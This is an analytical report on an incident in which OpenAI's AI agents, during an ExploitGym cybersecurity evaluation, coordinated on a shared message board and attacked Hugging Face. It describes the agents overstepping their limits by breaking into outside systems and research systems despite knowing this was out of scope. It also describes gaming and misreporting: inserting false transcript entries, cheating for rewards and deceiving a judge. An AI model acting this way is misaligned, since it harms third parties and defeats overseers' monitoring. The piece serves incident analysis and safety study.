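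The transcripts aren't entirely reliable either. About 7% contain false entries that agents inserted. The ones the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but more careful ones would be harder to spot. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine (26 June to 13 July), limited them to thirty verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning, and could redact anything not already public. They point out some redactions, including some of the background on how the internal model was trained, and say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in affected some judgment calls in the drafting.

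A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called the terms of access extremely restrictive and wanted outside investigators to have editorial independence. OpenAI gave the investigators much more data when they asked, but their remit did not cover what in training caused the behaviour or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. METR has said that a full investigation should trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

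### The agents knew they were out of bounds

In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found strong evidence that agents often recognised the activity as unintended. They found no agent that had concluded attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope", then continued because its task was impossible and others were doing it.

A few agents held back. One refused to join after recognising the activity as malicious, and another avoided actions that could disrupt Hugging Face's machines but carried on with the rest. Across all the transcripts, three to six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. The agents knew the limits and mostly ignored them, whereas a clear rule had greatly reduced searching in the experiment by Ludwig and colleagues.

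### Did the hidden scorer cause the search?

The agents were looking for information about a scorer they couldn't see, but that secrecy may not fully explain their behaviour, because OpenAI's agents had acted similarly when they weren't trying to learn about a scorer. In May, during training, one agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files, but its sandbox blocked the internet. It spent a long time trying to get online anyway. A few days later, another agent left a note asking for a file missing from its task.

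Both of those tasks were impossible as set, and so were many in ExploitGym. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the flaws may not allow a break-in. Wijk and colleagues report that the benchmark's creators estimate that roughly 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI found that no model had produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. This lower figure may leave out some impossible tasks that were counted as solved because an agent got the flag through a different flaw.

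Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Part of the difference could be because agents on hard tasks ran for longer and had more time to find the board. The difference is still the strongest evidence for any of the explanations. The agent that started the main board had spent seven hours on its task and decided it was impossible before asking the others for help.

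The models' persistence also mattered. OpenAI had trained the internal model to keep working for long periods, and agents with a larger allowance for reasoning were more likely to join the board. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they judged the flaw unusable. Those models attempted the same kinds of impossible task, but their runs lasted at most two hours, while some of OpenAI's lasted for days.

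Training had also rewarded some of this behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program it wasn't allowed to see. It got into the place where the program was stored, copied it and received the reward. OpenAI found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing rose over training runs that contributed to the internal model. At least for this model, this supports Gui's theory that models learn during training to search for answers, although Gui studied different models.

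The search became so large because the agents all got software from the same internal store, which didn't keep their activity separate and so broke the isolation between their sandboxes. An agent that found the board gained hundreds of helpers and a shared goal. Of 533 agents already active there, more than 90% took part in the attack. The shared store doesn't explain why the first agents were trying to cheat.

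Poor monitoring gave the agents more time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that staff traced a security tool's 27 June alert to agents using a message board, but decided not to stop the evaluation. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service and erased the board. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

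The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI didn't link it to its own agents until 20 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes OpenAI's monitoring as inadequate. OpenAI says the system it has since introduced, which reads models' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI detected the problem on 19 July only because agents were by then breaking into its own research systems. Some of those agents used a different internal model and material left behind by earlier agents.

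A later test suggests that hiding the scorer is not enough on its own to cause this behaviour. OpenAI measured how often a model compromised outside systems during ExploitGym runs. With the harness and instructions OpenAI gives customers, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth of the rate with its plainer research prompts. If the scorer was equally hidden in both conditions, something else must have caused the difference. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI changed the harness and the instructions together, so their effects can't be separated.

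OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the intrusion mainly as a security problem, but by September understood that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. That explanation fits the evidence better than secrecy alone. The impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to cheat, and their mistaken idea of the scorer determined what they tried to get around.

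Nobody has tested this by changing one factor at a time, and doing so with the same model would now be difficult. OpenAI has deactivated the model and restricted access to it, according to an update to its *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026).

### What disclosure would have changed

The agents already had a scoring rule from a public paper, and their instructions repeated the main part of it. They didn't know that OpenAI was enforcing only half of the rule, so the effect of disclosure depends on which scorer OpenAI would have disclosed.

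If OpenAI had told the agents that a correct flag was enough, they would have had little reason to investigate the scorer or break into Hugging Face, because they could already produce every flag. But they could also have passed every impossible task by cheating, which would have made the scores worthless.

If OpenAI had instead run the judge and described it accurately, submitting the flag alone should have failed. But the agents already thought they faced such a judge, and many of them responded by trying to deceive it. A fuller description might have saved them some of the research, but it could also have helped them tailor their records to the judge.

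Disclosure would probably have helped more if the agents had also had an acceptable way to report that a task was impossible. ExploitGym gives credit only for a successful break-in, so an agent that correctly identifies a task as impossible scores no better than one that fails. Zhong and colleagues found that letting agents report a faulty task greatly reduced cheating by some models, but their coding tasks were much shorter, so the effect might have been smaller here.

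The same problem can arise in the classifier's folder. If a tenth of the test labels are wrong at random, even a perfect classifier will score about 0.90. An agent told to keep working until it reaches 0.95 cannot finish honestly, whether or not it can read the grader code. The owner can check a sample of the labels before the run, limit the number of rounds, and accept a report that the target cannot be reached.
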